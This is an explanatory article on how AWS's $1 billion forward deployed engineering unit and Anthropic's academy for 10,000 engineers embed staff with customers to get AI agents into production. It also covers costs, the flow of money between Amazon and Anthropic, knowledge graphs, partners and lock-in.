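# How AWS and Anthropic Use Embedded Engineers to Show That AI Pays

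## What was reported in October 2026, and why the companies send engineers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the division of Amazon that rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet. Anthropic develops Claude, a family of AI models that write text and computer code and can work through long tasks with little supervision. AWS customers can use Claude and other AI models through a service called Amazon Bedrock, and they pay for what they use. In 2026 both companies invested in engineers who work inside a customer's team until an AI system is running there. These engineers are commonly called forward deployed engineers (FDEs).

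On 16 October 2026 the technology news site TechRadar published *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic* (Hale, 2026), which gave the engineers' purpose as "to prove AI is worth the investment". The companies' own statements describe two separate programmes, although TechRadar's wording could also describe a joint deployment to shared customers. AWS has a $1 billion unit, which AWS vice-president Francessca Vasquez, quoted by the trade news site Channel Dive, called "a separate business unit within AWS, not a standalone company". Anthropic set up a services firm with Wall Street investors and also runs an academy for engineers.

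AWS alone could account for the "thousands" in the headline. When it announced its unit in June, it described the workforce as numbering in the thousands (Quartz, 2026) and said it would hire some of these people and move others from elsewhere in the company. So "thousands" need not mean thousands of new jobs. TechRadar's headlines may also be unreliable for quantities. In July, *Amazon is spending billions on deploying engineers into customers* (Hale, 2026) referred to what AWS had announced as $1 billion.

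The engineers work for several different employers. AWS employs the members of its own unit. Anthropic also has FDEs, and eWeek's *Why Forward-Deployed Engineers Are in High Demand* (2025), citing the Financial Times, listed it with OpenAI and Cohere among the AI developers that were rapidly enlarging such teams. In May 2026 Anthropic added the separate services firm, whose other investors are Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, according to *The Pulse*, from the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. Anthropic's academy aims to train 10,000 engineers who work for customers or implementation partners (consultancies or IT services firms that install a vendor's technology). Anthropic calls both these trainees and its own staff in the role Frontier Deployed Engineers, so a count of people with that title includes many whom Anthropic does not employ.

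Partners make it even harder to add up the two companies' numbers meaningfully. Caylent, a consultancy that works with both AWS and Anthropic, has 125 FDEs, according to *AWS Star Caylent's FDE Push Drives Millions In AI ROI* (Haranas, 2026). If Caylent sent one of them through Anthropic's academy, that person could count towards Anthropic's target while building systems on AWS for a Caylent client.

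Who pays the engineer also matters for the claim in TechRadar's headline about whether AI is worth the investment. If a bank employs a trained engineer for a year, the salary is part of what the bank spent on AI. But if AWS lends the engineer and absorbs some of the cost, the project looks cheaper to the bank than it was.

### What a forward deployed engineer does

The Next Web (2026) defines a forward-deployed engineer as a technical specialist who works inside a client's business instead of from the vendor's offices. Much of the work is finding out how the business runs and recording it in a form that software can use. *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention*, from the research firm Forrester, gives the most specific account of this. AWS's engineers begin by installing a semantic layer, a set of definitions that tie the company's raw data to its business meaning,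 in the customer's AWS account. They connect it to the company's databases and add descriptions of what each data source contains. Then they publish the result as a knowledge graph, a map of things and the relations between them, with a version history and access rules.

A hypothetical retailer illustrates why companies send engineers. It wants an AI agent (a system that uses an AI model and software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) to approve refunds. The written policy allows refunds within thirty days, but staff give trade customers sixty, except in January, and only one long-serving employee knows why. An agent given only the written policy would refuse refunds that staff would approve, annoying the retailer's best accounts. Forrester's analysts argue that most large companies keep decades of such rules in spreadsheets, in exceptions and in the memory of long-serving staff, where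 agents cannot read them. In their view, the FDE's real product is a coded record of how the company makes decisions.

Getting that answer takes access to people. In ITPro's *Forward deployed engineers are big tech’s latest gambit to drive AI adoption*, Alastair Williamson-Pound, chief technology officer of the consultancy Mercator Digital, says FDEs matter because they can get past bureaucracy and reach decision-makers quickly. He has a commercial interest in the field, but his claim is plausible because an engineer who sits near the refunds desk can ask the staff there about January.

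Consultants may also spend months at a client's site, but FDEs differ from them partly in the software they work with. According to Forrester, consultants used to configure deterministic programs, which give the same output for the same input, to meet a written list of the client's requirements. An AI model can answer the same request in different ways, so a list of requirements isn't enough to establish whether the system works, and somebody has to test it on real cases and adjust it. An FDE should also leave behind a system in production, meaning one that does real work with real data and users, whereas a consultant may leave advice or a configured package.

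AWS drew a similar contrast in a message to its partners, which Cloud Wars reproduced: "The shift is from counsel to outcomes." AWS told them that whoever delivers outcomes first "wins the architecture relationship for the future". Delivering first also benefits the supplier, because the team that builds a company's first working AI system chooses the databases, the security tools and the route by which requests reach a model, all of which are tedious to replace later. Unlike a consultant, who can in principle recommend any vendor, an FDE on a vendor's payroll has little reason to build on a competitor's service.

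Sales engineers also work for the vendor, but they traditionally give demonstrations and answer technical questions to persuade the customer to sign a contract. AI companies now separate the two jobs less clearly. Makhana Mornings' *What global AI companies are hiring for in India* (2026) describes a vacancy at Anthropic in Bengaluru for an Applied AI Architect, who would assess where Claude fits in a business, design its connections to existing systems and develop tests of how well it performs the customer's tasks. Anthropic classes the position as pre-sales even though the duties extend into deployment. In CX Network's *Forward deployed engineers*, Andrae Kirkland, an adviser to the trade publication, describes the FDE as a mixture of business consultant, software engineer and solution architect (a specialist in fitting cloud services together).

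The model comes from Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments and large businesses and that coined the term more than a decade ago. The Miami Herald's *Amazon launches $1B Forward Deployed Engineering unit* recounts how Palantir's engineers became known for spending months at a time inside government agencies and Fortune 500 companies. Their purpose was to build systems alongside the staff rather than train them to use finished software. The engineers also saw which features customers lacked and told the people who planned Palantir's product, faster, in Forrester's judgement, than any customer advisory board could have. Unlike an ordinary consultancy, which has no product of its own to improve, a software company can sell the resulting improvements to many other customers.

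The AI version of the role is more recent. Palantir launched its Artificial Intelligence Platform in early 2023 and paired it with FDEs who connected the software to customers' daily operations. CX Today's *Forget the Model Wars. Vendors Are Now Competing on Enterprise AI Deployment* credits the combination with speeding up Palantir's commercial sales. This is a precedent for AWS and Anthropic, but it shows that embedded engineers paid off for Palantir, not necessarily for its customers.

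By 2026 the FDE title was spreading quickly. IANS's *India's 'Forward Deployed Engineer' job postings surge 19-fold* (2026) reports figures from the jobs site Indeed showing that employers in India posted nearly 19 times as many FDE vacancies in June 2026 as a year earlier. The multiple fell to nearly 16 in July and a little over six in August. Growth that fast usually starts from a small number, and some of it may be relabelling. Val Henderson, Caylent's chief executive, told Haranas that the easy course is to "slap an FDE title on this person". She looks for a combination of engineering skill, fluency with AI and a feel for customers.

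### What Amazon has to earn back

Amazon expects about $220 billion in capital spending in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. In February it planned to spend $200 billion, and in July it raised that by a tenth, D'Innocenzio (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. The total includes robots and satellites, but most of it goes to AWS. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), an account of Amazon's October earnings call on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the company told investors the 2027 figure will be significantly higher.

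The effect shows in free cash flow, the cash a business generates from operations minus what it spends on property and equipment. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion for the twelve months to the end of September and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion, so its net purchases of property and equipment came to about $211 billion. Amazon attributed the change mainly to investment in AI. In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) had still reported positive free cash flow of $1.2 billion. By the summer the figure was minus $7.6 billion, as Haranas (2026) reported in August in *AWS $169B Run Rate, ‘Favorable’ $220B Investment And AI Enterprise Vision*. AWS became more profitable over the same months. Its operating income reached $16.6 billion in the second quarter (Amazon, 2026) and rose again in the third.

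| Quarter | AWS operating income | Amazon's free cash flow over the preceding twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | $11.4 billion | $14.8 billion |
| First quarter 2026 | $14.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Second quarter 2026 | $16.6 billion | −$7.6 billion |
| Third quarter 2026 | $17.8 billion | −$42.4 billion |

Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when the company published its third-quarter figures. D'Innocenzio attributed the drop to Amazon's core operations and to concern about how fast it was using up cash. She also noted that investors were watching for signs that the AI spending had begun to pay off.

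If AWS can already sell all its capacity, it is not obvious why it would add thousands of engineers to find customers. Its sales grew 39.3% in the third quarter, to $46 billion. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up". Randall Hunt, Caylent's chief technology officer, told Haranas that Amazon was funding demand it already had.

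The most likely explanation is that the equipment will outlast the current rush. By Hunt's figures, a server pays for itself within three years and stays in use for another two or three, while a data centre depreciates over more than thirty. AWS will therefore still need paying customers in 2030 for a server it installs in late 2026. Jassy has also forecast growth of over 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would mean customers paying AWS about twice as much in 2028 as in 2026. Some of those customers are AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which buy computing power and resell it as AI. Their orders depend on businesses and consumers continuing to pay for that AI. A company that gained nothing from a pilot (a limited trial that the business does not yet depend on) has little reason to double its spending.

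The engineers cost little compared with these sums. Amazon's capital spending of $220 billion a year is about $600 million a day, so the $1 billion that AWS has set aside for its unit is less than two days of it. A small change in customers' habits would be enough to justify the unit to Amazon, but justifying it to each customer is much harder.

### The money between Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic. Colvin and Robison (2023) reported in Fortune that commentators saw its first investment, $1.25 billion in 2023, as a sign that AWS was scrambling to catch up with Microsoft and Google in AI. By October 2026 Amazon had invested $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), which drew on Amazon's quarterly filing and on the S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public.

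The investment has grown to several times its cost. Fortune (2026) put Amazon's holding in June at $74.2 billion on paper, made up of $42.2 billion in convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and $32 billion in nonvoting preferred stock. That estimate was based on Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion. Amazon had meanwhile invested another $5 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more.

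Amazon records these paper gains as profit. In the first quarter of 2026, its net income of $30.3 billion included $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic. In the second quarter, its non-operating income, most of it from Anthropic, was $53.4 billion, more than three times AWS's operating income. None of these gains are cash, so Amazon could report rising profits in the first half of the year while its free cash flow turned negative.

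Anthropic has since gone public, pricing its shares at $83 on 18 November and listing them on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Ortutay, 2026). That is nearly four times the valuation behind Fortune's estimate. The offering raised $81.3 billion, which *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) describes as a record. Anthropic received all but about $2 billion of that, before fees. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The value of Amazon's stake therefore now rises and falls with how much investors expect businesses to spend on Claude.

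Anthropic, in turn, has committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS through April 2036. Spread evenly, that is about $11 billion a year, or about 6% of AWS's current annual rate of sales. The AWS commitment is only part of what Anthropic owes. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went through the company's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and put its total commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, with $131 billion in cash. The proceeds of the share sale bring the cash to about a quarter of the commitments, and customers have to supply most of the rest. Anthropic's cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz also noted that its very fast growth slowed in the third quarter.

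### How a customer's usage pays both companies

Suppose the retailer with the refunds desk puts its agent into production on Bedrock. For each refund request, the agent sends the model a few pages of text, such as the order history and the relevant rules, and the model returns a decision and instructions for other software. Vendors usually bill by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. AWS collects the payment, and Anthropic receives revenue from the sale. The retailer pays AWS separately for the databases and storage the agent uses. Jassy described this to investors as a flywheel, in which data and applications already in AWS create demand for AI, and the AI then uses more of AWS's ordinary computing, storage and networking.

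If the retailer buys Claude directly from Anthropic, AWS can still earn money from it, because Anthropic runs much of its work on machines rented from AWS. When Amazon announced its additional $5 billion investment, it said AWS remained Anthropic's primary provider for training and cloud computing.

A pilot brings in very little revenue by either route. Ten employees who try out an agent for a month use few tokens, and the retailer can end the trial without disrupting its work. An agent that handles every refund uses tokens all day, and the retailer would have to hire people back if it removed the agent. AWS and Anthropic therefore gain far more from one system in production than from several pilots. Many pilots never reach production, so both companies use embedded engineers to help get them there.

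Amazon reported in its third-quarter results that Bedrock's token volume was nearly 17 times that of a year earlier, and that Fortune 500 companies were spending nearly seven times as much on it. According to EconoTimes, cloud marketplaces such as AWS's supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. These figures are good evidence that businesses are buying, but weaker evidence that the purchases pay off. Return on investment (ROI) is benefit minus cost, divided by cost, over a stated period, and higher spending raises the cost whether or not any benefit follows. Customers don't usually increase their spending sevenfold on something useless, but with boards asking about AI that year, some may have bought first and planned to check the benefits later.

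The two companies' interests only partly overlap. AWS also sells OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 through Bedrock. Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models to coexist within two or three years, and most large companies to use several of them. An AWS engineer who builds the refunds agent on an OpenAI model helps AWS but, apart from Amazon's shareholding, does nothing for Anthropic. Anthropic also has other allies among the cloud companies, and according to the S-1, Google has an option to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares. Each company therefore has its own reason to have engineers, or people it has trained, present when a customer chooses what to build on.

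## The $1 billion AWS engineering unit

AWS announced its Forward Deployed Engineering unit on 30 June 2026, at a two-day customer event in Washington. Francessca Vasquez, AWS's vice-president of frontier AI engineering and services, leads the unit. AWS had lent engineers to customers for years, but Vasquez told CNBC that the company had never put them "in one business unit with a common rubric of deployment", Quartz reported. Amazon says many of the engineers build AWS's own AI services.

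The $1 billion comes entirely from Amazon's balance sheet, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI brought in outside investors for their deployment companies. Bensinger, reporting for Reuters, called it an initial commitment. The money covers more than salaries. *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (Constellation Research, 2026) also lists cash, credits, allocations to partners and market development funds, which a vendor gives its partners to find customers. In *AWS Unleashes New FDE Competency To Get Agentic AI Into Production* (Haranas, 2026), Julia Chen, AWS's vice-president for its core partner business, says the billion pays for work by AWS, work by partners and some joint work. AWS's announcement gave no period for the spending, so the annual budget could be the full $1 billion or a fraction of it.

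### How many engineers, and from where

AWS is recruiting for the unit inside and outside the company, after Amazon cut more than 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and June 2026. The new posts are senior and involve direct work with clients, according to The Next Web's *AWS is spending $1bn to put its engineers inside customers’ offices* (2026), so people who lost other corporate jobs may not qualify for them.

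Reports of the unit's size conflict. Bensinger wrote that AWS planned on "thousands" of employees but gave no specifics. The Next Web reported that the unit would start with thousands, while Constellation Research reported hundreds. Hundreds seems more likely for the first months, since AWS still had to do much of the hiring.

Five months later, AWS executives talked to the trade press about schedules, credentials and demand at re:Invent, the company's annual conference in Las Vegas. The coverage in *AWS’ $1B FDE Push* (Haranas, 2026) and *Forward-deployed engineering scales physical AI* (Stevens, 2026) includes neither a headcount nor a number of finished projects. The most specific staffing figure came from Jay Modh, chief executive of the AWS partner Intuitive.AI, who says in Haranas (2026) that his firm deployed about 42 of its own FDEs in a single month on projects for Fortune 100 companies,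 in a joint effort with AWS.

There is also some doubt about who counts as an FDE. R "Ray" Wang, chief executive of Constellation Research, complains of "fake FDEs" who are really sales staff. He thinks a real FDE solves the customer's problem while building what the customer needed into the vendor's product. AWS can make a good case that engineers who already write its AI services qualify, but it would have a weaker one for anyone it moved from an advisory job. In June, AWS was still working out how to supply industry-specific knowledge.

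### The Generative AI Innovation Center

AWS already had a team doing similar work. It set up a machine learning lab in 2017 that grew into the Generative AI Innovation Center, and it has now moved the center's staff into the new unit, Channel Dive reported. Amazon launched the center in June 2023 with $100 million and doubled the investment two years later, according to *Amazon’s AWS launched a gen AI innovation lab for customers* (Kell, 2025). By December 2025, the center's scientists, engineers and strategists had worked with well over 1,000 customers, including Nasdaq, Ryanair and Formula 1.

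AWS told Kell that more than 65% of the Innovation Center's projects in 2025 had gone into production. Kell compared this with studies in which the vast majority of generative AI pilots fail. The best known, from MIT's NANDA initiative, found that 95% of companies' pilots had no measurable effect on the business. But the two percentages measure different things, because a system can be in production without saving any money. Sri Elaprolu, the Innovation Center's director, made the same point to Kell. If customers or staff don't take up a system after its launch, he said, "you just lost all of the ROI" you were expecting.

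The rate also depends on when the counting starts. Cox Automotive, the company behind Autotrader and Kelley Blue Book, considered more than 57 ideas for AI agents and put 20 into full production, about a third. In the summer of 2025, about 100 Cox and AWS employees split into six teams to explore new agents, and by December all six concepts were in pilots with customers. Cox would look cautious if the count started with the ideas, but would have no failures if it started with the six concepts.

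When the Innovation Center opened in 2023, a project could reach production in six to eight weeks, or 42 to 56 days. AWS says its new unit cuts deployments "from months to days", but the unit's standard engagement (one fixed period of work by embedded engineers at one customer) lasts about 45 days. The main change may be how much the engineers attempt in that time. In *AWS launches forward-deployed engineering team to speed enterprise agentic AI adoption* (Dotson, 2026), Vasquez says the aim is now to take on "a true business workflow end-to-end". For example, automating all of a retailer's refunds in 45 days would be much more impressive than adding a chatbot to its website.

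### From the first meeting to a working system

AWS wants customers that have finished experimenting, and it mainly targets regulated industries, financial services and government. Companies apply through their existing AWS sales team. The first customers included the Allen Institute, Cox Automotive, the NBA, the NFL, Ricoh and Southwest Airlines.

Joshua Bushman of World Wide Technology (WWT), a large American IT services firm, told Haranas that by the time the engineers arrive, customers have usually decided where the system will run and which model it will use, such as one from Anthropic or OpenAI on Bedrock. He gave this as the reason 45 to 90 days is feasible. That timeline excludes the months a company may have spent making those decisions.

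At the Innovation Center, a project began with a workshop of several hours for the customer's business managers, its technologists and the people who look after its data. Elaprolu said that in some cases the three groups had never met to discuss the idea. AWS then checked the quality and volume of the data and whether the team could access it, and agreed with the customer on what return to expect and by when. The same staff now belong to the new unit, so its projects probably start in much the same way. AWS's schedule, called AI 45, allows 45 minutes to find an idea, 45 hours to build a prototype and 45 days for the engagement, although Mitchell, an AWS director, told Constellation Research that the time varies with the task.

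The unit's engineers work in pods of five or six alongside the customer's business, engineering and security staff. (Bensinger reports that AWS sends five to six pods to customers, but Quartz, Channel Dive and The Next Web all report five or six people per pod.) Alla Simoneau, who heads the unit's work on robots and other physical machines, called her team "an extended bench" for the customer's engineers. She told theCUBE, a paid media partner of re:Invent, that a project usually takes 45 days. Hardware makes that schedule harder to keep because the data, model and machine must all work together before the job is finished.

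AI agents write much of the code. In AWS's method, the AI-Driven Development Lifecycle, agents do the work in every phase of a software project while engineers guide them and verify the results. For the hypothetical retailer, an agent might write the code that looks up an order and checks the refund period. An engineer would read the code, run it on old refunds and ask the refunds desk staff about the cases it got wrong. Agents can greatly reduce the time spent writing code, but they can't do much about other delays, such as waiting for a finance director who is away.

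In *AWS re:Invent 2026* (Millward, 2026), AWS's marketing chief, Julia White, warns that companies that added agents to their existing processes saw little improvement, and says they should redesign the process from scratch instead. Her advice is in tension with the pod's other main task, recording how the company makes decisions now. Some old rules exist for good reasons, while others have never been questioned. The pod has a month and a half to find out which kind the retailer's January exception is.

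### What the knowledge graph adds

AWS's method centres on the semantic layer and the knowledge graph (a map of relations) that the pod builds from it. Mitchell expected AWS to install a semantic layer in almost every engagement.

A database records some relations but can leave out others that an agent needs. Suppose the retailer's order system lists customer 4471 with the category code "T", and its billing system lists the same firm as account B-209. An agent with access to both databases can retrieve every order and every invoice, but it can't reliably tell that "T" means a trade customer, that 4471 and B-209 are the same firm, or that trade customers get sixty days for refunds except in January. Eric Avidon explains in TechTarget's *AWS latest to introduce context layer for agentic AI* that agents without such context draw inferences from the information they have, and those inferences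 can be wrong.

In the knowledge graph, the order links to the customer, the customer to the category "trade", the category to the sixty-day rule and the rule to its January exception. The agent follows these links to decide whether to approve the refund. Software can find some of the links, for instance when two tables share a tax number, but not a rule that nobody has written down. AWS sells the technology as AWS Context, and DBTA's *AWS Context Streamlines Intelligence for AI Agents* describes how the customer's data staff review the relationships that the software has inferred, approve them for use and add definitions and rules by hand. An engineer who has sat near the refunds desk is most useful for this work.

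The graph also limits what an agent can see. AWS Context checks each query against the permissions of the person or system behind it and records what the agent looked at. Donald Farmer, founder of the consultancy TreeHive Strategy, told TechTarget that this was the best idea in AWS's announcement. Jake Dolezal of McKnight Consulting Group said a shared graph would also give the whole company one set of definitions, whereas teams have so far tended to build their own systems for finding documents and passing them to a model.

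Both analysts had reservations. The graph adjusts to how agents use it, so if many agents rely on a combination of tables, it spreads to others without human review. Farmer pointed out that this "assumes the agents are getting things right". If several agents match refunds to delivery addresses instead of billing accounts, the graph could pass the mistake on to every other agent, possibly without anybody noticing. Dolezal complained that AWS had designed its tools around stored data, while agents increasingly need live data. For example, a refunds agent working from last night's copy of the warehouse records won't find a parcel returned this morning.

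AWS made AWS Context generally available in December 2026, and creating and storing a graph is free for data in supported AWS services (Lagonsin, 2026, *AWS launches context graph to help AI agents on data*). A company can therefore now get the software without a pod. A pod adds interviewing, testing and judgement about which rules to keep.

### The handover

AWS plans for the customer's engineers to watch at first, then build alongside the pod, and finally run the system alone. When the pod leaves, the customer should have the working system, the knowledge graph, design documents, and runbooks (instructions for routine operation and for handling faults). It should also have some employees who know the system well enough to teach others.

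Vasquez told CIO Dive that the pod works at the customer's site at first, but that the agents should keep running there for the long term. Some of the engineers may stay too, since Constellation Research reports that AWS expects them to take on further projects for the same customers. A second project could mean that the first one paid off, but it could equally mean that the customer couldn't do the next one alone. AWS would record a satisfied client in both cases.

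### Who pays, and for what

AWS says it structures the work around "shared goals and business results, not billable hours". Constellation Research describes the price as fixed, but AWS did not give the amount in its announcement.

Suppose a pod of six works eight-hour days for 45 calendar days, or about 32 working days. A consultancy charging $200 an hour would bill about $307,000 for those 1,536 hours. If the job took twice as long, the bill would double. Under a fixed price of $307,000, the customer would pay the same in both cases and AWS would bear the cost of the delay. AWS would then have good reason to finish quickly, but also to keep the project narrow and to argue about anything the customer asked for later.

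A third type of contract would pay AWS only for a result, such as a one-fifth drop in the retailer's cost per refund. Forrester reads AWS's terms roughly this way, and argues that a provider paid on the outcome takes on the integration risk that customers have historically borne alone. By contrast, under a fixed price for a working refunds agent, AWS earns its fee once the agent works, even if the retailer saves nothing. The phrase "not billable hours" rules out only the first type of contract, so a customer would have to read its own agreement to find out which of the others it had signed.

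Vasquez told Bensinger that AWS would measure the unit by how quickly customers develop a new product or learn new skills, which suggests that AWS is mainly focused on delivery. Faster delivery adds value only if the system saves money. For example, a system that saves $10,000 a week is worth $60,000 more if it starts six weeks earlier.

The fee may also be lower than what the work costs AWS. Part of the $1 billion goes to cash and credits, and partners expect AWS to contribute to their projects too. This help makes the price of a customer's first project a poor guide to the price of its second. After the handover, the customer pays for the tokens, databases and storage that the agents use, regardless of what it paid for the pod.

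### How many customers the unit could serve

AWS has given too little information for a forecast, but a rough calculation shows the scale. If the unit has 2,000 engineers, the smallest number that "thousands" reasonably implies, and they work in pods of six, it has about 333 pods. Each pod could complete at most eight 45-day engagements a year, for a total of about 2,700.

| Engineers (assumed) | Ceiling if each engagement takes 45 days | Ceiling if each takes 90 days |
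|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 670 a year | about 330 a year |
| 2,000 | about 2,700 a year | about 1,300 a year |
| 5,000 | about 6,700 a year | about 3,300 a year |

The true number will be lower, because the calculation leaves out holidays, training, gaps between customers and engineers who stay on for a second project. Chen estimated at re:Invent that engagements would reach production in 45 to 90 days, so the right-hand column may be the better guide. For comparison, the Innovation Center worked with well over 1,000 customers in two and a half years, or more than 400 a year. AWS would need a large but not absurd increase to get near 2,700.

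Divided among 2,000 engineers, $1 billion is $500,000 each. That would probably pay for a senior engineer for more than a year, but the $1 billion also has to cover the credits and the partners' share. If AWS spent it all in one year and completed the maximum of 2,700 engagements, each would cost AWS about $375,000. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS kept an average of about 39 cents of each dollar of sales as operating profit ($17.8 billion of operating income on $46 billion of sales). If it earned the same margin on additional sales and charged the customer no fee, an engagement would have to bring in nearly $1 million of additional sales for AWS to break even. A large company that runs its daily work on agents could plausibly spend that much over a few years. If each engagement took 90 days instead of 45, the break-even figure would be closer to $2 million.

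The customer pays the $1 million that makes the engagement profitable for AWS. To profit as well, it needs savings or new revenue greater than that $1 million plus the cost of its own staff's time.

### Does the customer end up independent?

Analysts doubt AWS's promise of self-sufficiency more than any other part of its plan. Forrester argues that companies which sell platforms use FDEs to increase "consumption and stickiness". As a customer's data, procedures and rules accumulate on one vendor's platform, moving to another becomes more expensive. Forrester accepts that the engineering is real and benefits the customer. The Next Web expects AWS to earn its money back through "stickier, larger cloud contracts". After re:Invent, the technology analyst Dion Hinchcliffe went further, arguing in *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight* (2026) that AWS wanted to govern agents' work as well as supply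 the computing power for it.

AWS replies that the customer keeps the knowledge. The graph is stored in the customer's account and the expertise is in its code, so the company loses neither when a consultant changes jobs. AWS also publishes key elements of the graph in Apache Iceberg, an open format for data tables that other companies' software can read. DBTA reports that customers can therefore use any compatible tool with that information.

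This is a good answer to the worry about depending on AWS's engineers. A retailer whose staff can run and repair the refunds agent no longer needs the pod. But it still needs AWS, because the agent checks permissions through AWS's identity system, reads data through AWS's catalogues and sends its requests to a model through Bedrock. If the retailer wanted to move to Google Cloud, it could take the exported definitions, the documents and its employees' knowledge, but it would have to rebuild much of the rest. Both sides of the argument can therefore be right, because customers can become independent of AWS's engineers while becoming more dependent on its services.

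How much this matters depends on how much of the customer's technology was already on AWS. Cox Automotive began migrating in 2018 and already had nearly all its technology there, apart from a few businesses it has acquired, so a knowledge graph adds little to its existing commitment. A company that spreads its data over three clouds to keep its suppliers competing has more to lose, because free graphs for data in AWS services give it a reason to bring that data together on AWS. Either company could change AI models more easily than clouds, since Bedrock offers several.

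Forrester recommends that companies treat FDEs as training wheels and employ such engineers themselves within about two years. It cites Uber, which in 2026 sent 30 of its engineers who were best with AI to sit with its finance, legal and HR staff for two weeks at a time. Sixteen such teams ran over two months. One financial report that had taken two days now took ten minutes, and allocating capital across 150 cities went from 15 hours to 30 minutes. Uber is a software company with plenty of engineers, so a regional insurer would struggle to do the same this year. Forrester says that almost no large company can yet staff such teams alone. But Uber's case shows that embedding engineers can work just as well without a vendor.

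Mahesh Kumar, marketing chief of the data software company Acceldata, proposes in TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?* that customers judge such projects by measures that include sustained use and self-sufficiency. He also thinks the need for FDEs should fall as AI products mature. AWS could fairly easily provide evidence on use and self-sufficiency by reporting how many customers were still using their systems a year after the pod left and how many had built another without help. Its June announcement could not have included these figures because the unit was new, but the Innovation Center has been working with customers since 2023.

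### The version that partners run

AWS also wants implementation partners to do this work. In *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners*, Pinapala describes a programme in which consulting firms build dedicated teams of engineers with AWS credentials. Vasquez had told Channel Dive in June that she could imagine other firms leading engagements, but "I don't think we're fully there yet". At the time, engagements usually used a pod of AWS staff or a mixed pod of AWS and partner engineers.

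By October AWS had created credentials for individual engineers in three subjects. Ground covers company data and its business meaning, Orchestrate covers building dependable agents, and Prove covers testing, security and human control. Candidates must demonstrate their skills in a working AWS environment. At re:Invent AWS added a credential for firms, the FDE Competency. An applicant must be in one of AWS's upper partner tiers, already hold its AI and data competencies, and show a dedicated FDE practice with a record of customer projects.

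The firm must also have built what AWS calls a harness, a reusable kit for delivering such projects. It includes tests for agents, tools for running them, connectors to other software, and ontologies, which are formal lists of the things in an industry and how they relate. Chen said the partner would own this kit permanently. That suits the partner, whose second retail project should go faster than its first. But the first retailer might object, because its refund rules helped shape the kit and the partner's next client could be a competitor. The contract would have to separate general knowledge about retail from the exceptions that belong to the client.

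Partners quoted in the trade press are enthusiastic. In *AWS AI Director On Forward Deployed Engineers And Partners’ ‘Clear’ Path Ahead* (Haranas, 2026), Sepehr Noorizadeh, president of BizCloud Experts, says of the AWS unit that "it's not a competitor to us". He reasons that somebody has to install the systems at scale after AWS's engineers have solved the first problem. Bushman said that the FDE Competency would bring WWT funding and customers that AWS had found. Randall Hunt, Caylent's technology chief, and Modh also welcomed AWS's plans.

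All four firms rely on AWS for some of their business, so their executives have reason not to criticise the unit publicly. Still, their optimism has a sound basis for now. Ruba Borno, who heads AWS's partner organisation, told Haranas that there was "absolutely more demand than supply" for this kind of work. While that lasts, AWS won't necessarily take work from its partners when it takes on a project. Forrester adds that platform companies can staff hundreds of embedded engineers, while only the big global integrators can staff thousands. Smaller firms have less reason for confidence. Channel Dive doubted whether AWS and its rivals would include regional resellers and managed service providers, which run IT systems for local businesses, and most of these would struggle to meet the conditions for the FDE Competency.

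If demand slackens, AWS will be in an unusually strong position because it sets the standard that partners must meet, refers some customers to them, pays part of their costs and has its own pods that can do the same job. Chen explains in *AWS’ 10 Big Partner Launches At re:Invent 2026* (Haranas, 2026) that from 2027 AWS will base partner incentives on the measurable AWS revenue each partner brings in. A partner that halved the tokens used by the retailer's refunds agent would save its client money but could reduce its own incentive payment.

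## Anthropic's academy for 10,000 engineers

Anthropic's academy trains people who work for other companies, whereas AWS pays the engineers in its own pods. Anthropic announced on 2 October 2026 that it was committing $100 million to training 10,000 Frontier Deployed Engineers by the end of 2027 (*Claude Frontier Academy*, 2026). The first trainees come from five consulting and IT services firms (Accenture, Deloitte, Capgemini, McKinsey and Bain), two banks (Morgan Stanley and Commonwealth Bank of Australia), the drug maker Novo Nordisk and other companies. They stay on their employers' payrolls throughout.

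After the training, the consultancies' engineers will probably spend much of their time on clients' projects, while the banks and Novo Nordisk can use theirs internally. The training could therefore save a bank money or help a consultancy sell more projects.

Anthropic's training schemes have confusingly similar names. Claude Academy, which opened in September 2026, is a website with 27 courses and 426 lessons. Claude Frontier Academy is the wider organisation, and its first programme is the Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency. Steve Corfield, Anthropic's global head of business development and partnerships, said in an interview that the whole $100 million goes to the residency (Millward, 2026, *Anthropic’s Steve Corfield On Claude Frontier Academy, Adding 10,000 AI Engineers*). Anthropic expects to add programmes for executives and other office staff later. The academy is separate from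 the services firm that Anthropic set up with outside investors.

### From nomination to badge

Engineers can join only through their employer, which asks its Anthropic account team whether it is eligible and then nominates senior software engineers who still do hands-on work. Millward (2026), in *Anthropic Invests $100M Into Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency*, lists the main criteria: a grasp of engineering fundamentals, communication skills, and experience of building with large language models and helping colleagues adopt AI. Nominees don't need to have built an AI agent before, but each must have a named Claude project to lead when they return.

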